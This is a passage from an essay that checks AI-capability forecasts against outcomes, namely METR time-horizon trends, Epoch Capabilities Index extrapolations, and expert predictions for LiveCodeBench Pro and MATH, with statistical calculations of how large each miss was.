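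Some critics think the forecasts miss by much more on real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the length of tasks OpenAI's models complete inside the company with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend imply. This comparison covers only a few months and a different kind of task, so it is weak evidence on whether METR's trend predicts METR's own measurements. It is still a reason not to treat a forecast of the time horizon as a forecast of how much office work models can do.

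### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecast of an average over many benchmarks should suffer less from the faults of any one test. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale on which models from different years can be compared. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.7 in December 2025, when the record was rising by about 15 points a year. Extending that rate by almost nine months gives

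$$154.7 + 15 \times 0.73 \approx 165.6$$

for early September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release then, scored 167.

The calculation is 1.4 points too low, or about five weeks of progress at the assumed rate. Scores for the same model differ by up to a point between editions of the index, so much of this error could come from revisions. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, the same rate gives 166.1, which reduces the error to 0.9 points. The simplest baseline, repeating GPT-5.2 Pro's score, would have missed by 12.3 points, far more than the trend did. But this is only one result, and nobody seems to have registered this forecast in advance.

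The next record fitted the trend less well. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Extending the line from GPT-5.2 Pro to that date gives 168.5, which is at least 5.5 points too low, or more than four months of progress. A correct forecast would have needed a rate of about 21 points a year.

Part of that gap could come from a change in the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new way of calculating it that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates, and scores from before and after such a change may not be comparable. But Bogaart and colleagues also say that Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the trend for reasoning models before Astra, so a change in the index is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

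Other evidence also points to faster progress, at least at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a November 2026 METR report on Anthropic's version of the index. According to the report, scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A forecast that the public record would also grow at 1.9 times its old rate from December 2025 would have predicted scores of about 175 for GPT-6 Astra and 181 for Claude Fable 5.2. It would have missed both scores by more than the constant-rate forecast did.

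### Forecasts by experts

Experts can allow for developments that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a new training method. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts to forecast scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The panel expected 14%, but GPT-5.2 solved 5 of 15, or 33%.

The forecast was 19 points too low on a test where each problem is worth 6.7 points. The Wilson interval for 5 correct answers out of 15 is 15% to 58%, so the forecast of 14% was just outside it. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time. If five such models took the test and their results were independent, at least one would do so 22% of the time, which matters if the forecast is for the best score so far. The result suggests that the panel's forecast was too low, but one more wrong answer would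 have put it inside the interval.

An earlier expert forecast missed by far more than noise could explain. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score on MATH in June 2022. Their central forecast was about 13%, but the best score was about 50%. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so the binomial standard error is 0.7 points, compared with 12 on LiveCodeBench Pro. The miss was therefore more than 50 standard errors, although in percentage points it was only twice as large as the miss on LiveCodeBench Pro.

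Some of that error came from how Google tested Minerva, the model that set the record. Google sampled many solutions to each problem and graded only the most common answer. With a single solution per problem, Minerva scored about 34%. A forecaster who had assumed one attempt per problem could reasonably attribute 16 of the 37 points to the test procedure, but the remaining 21 points would still be about 30 standard errors.
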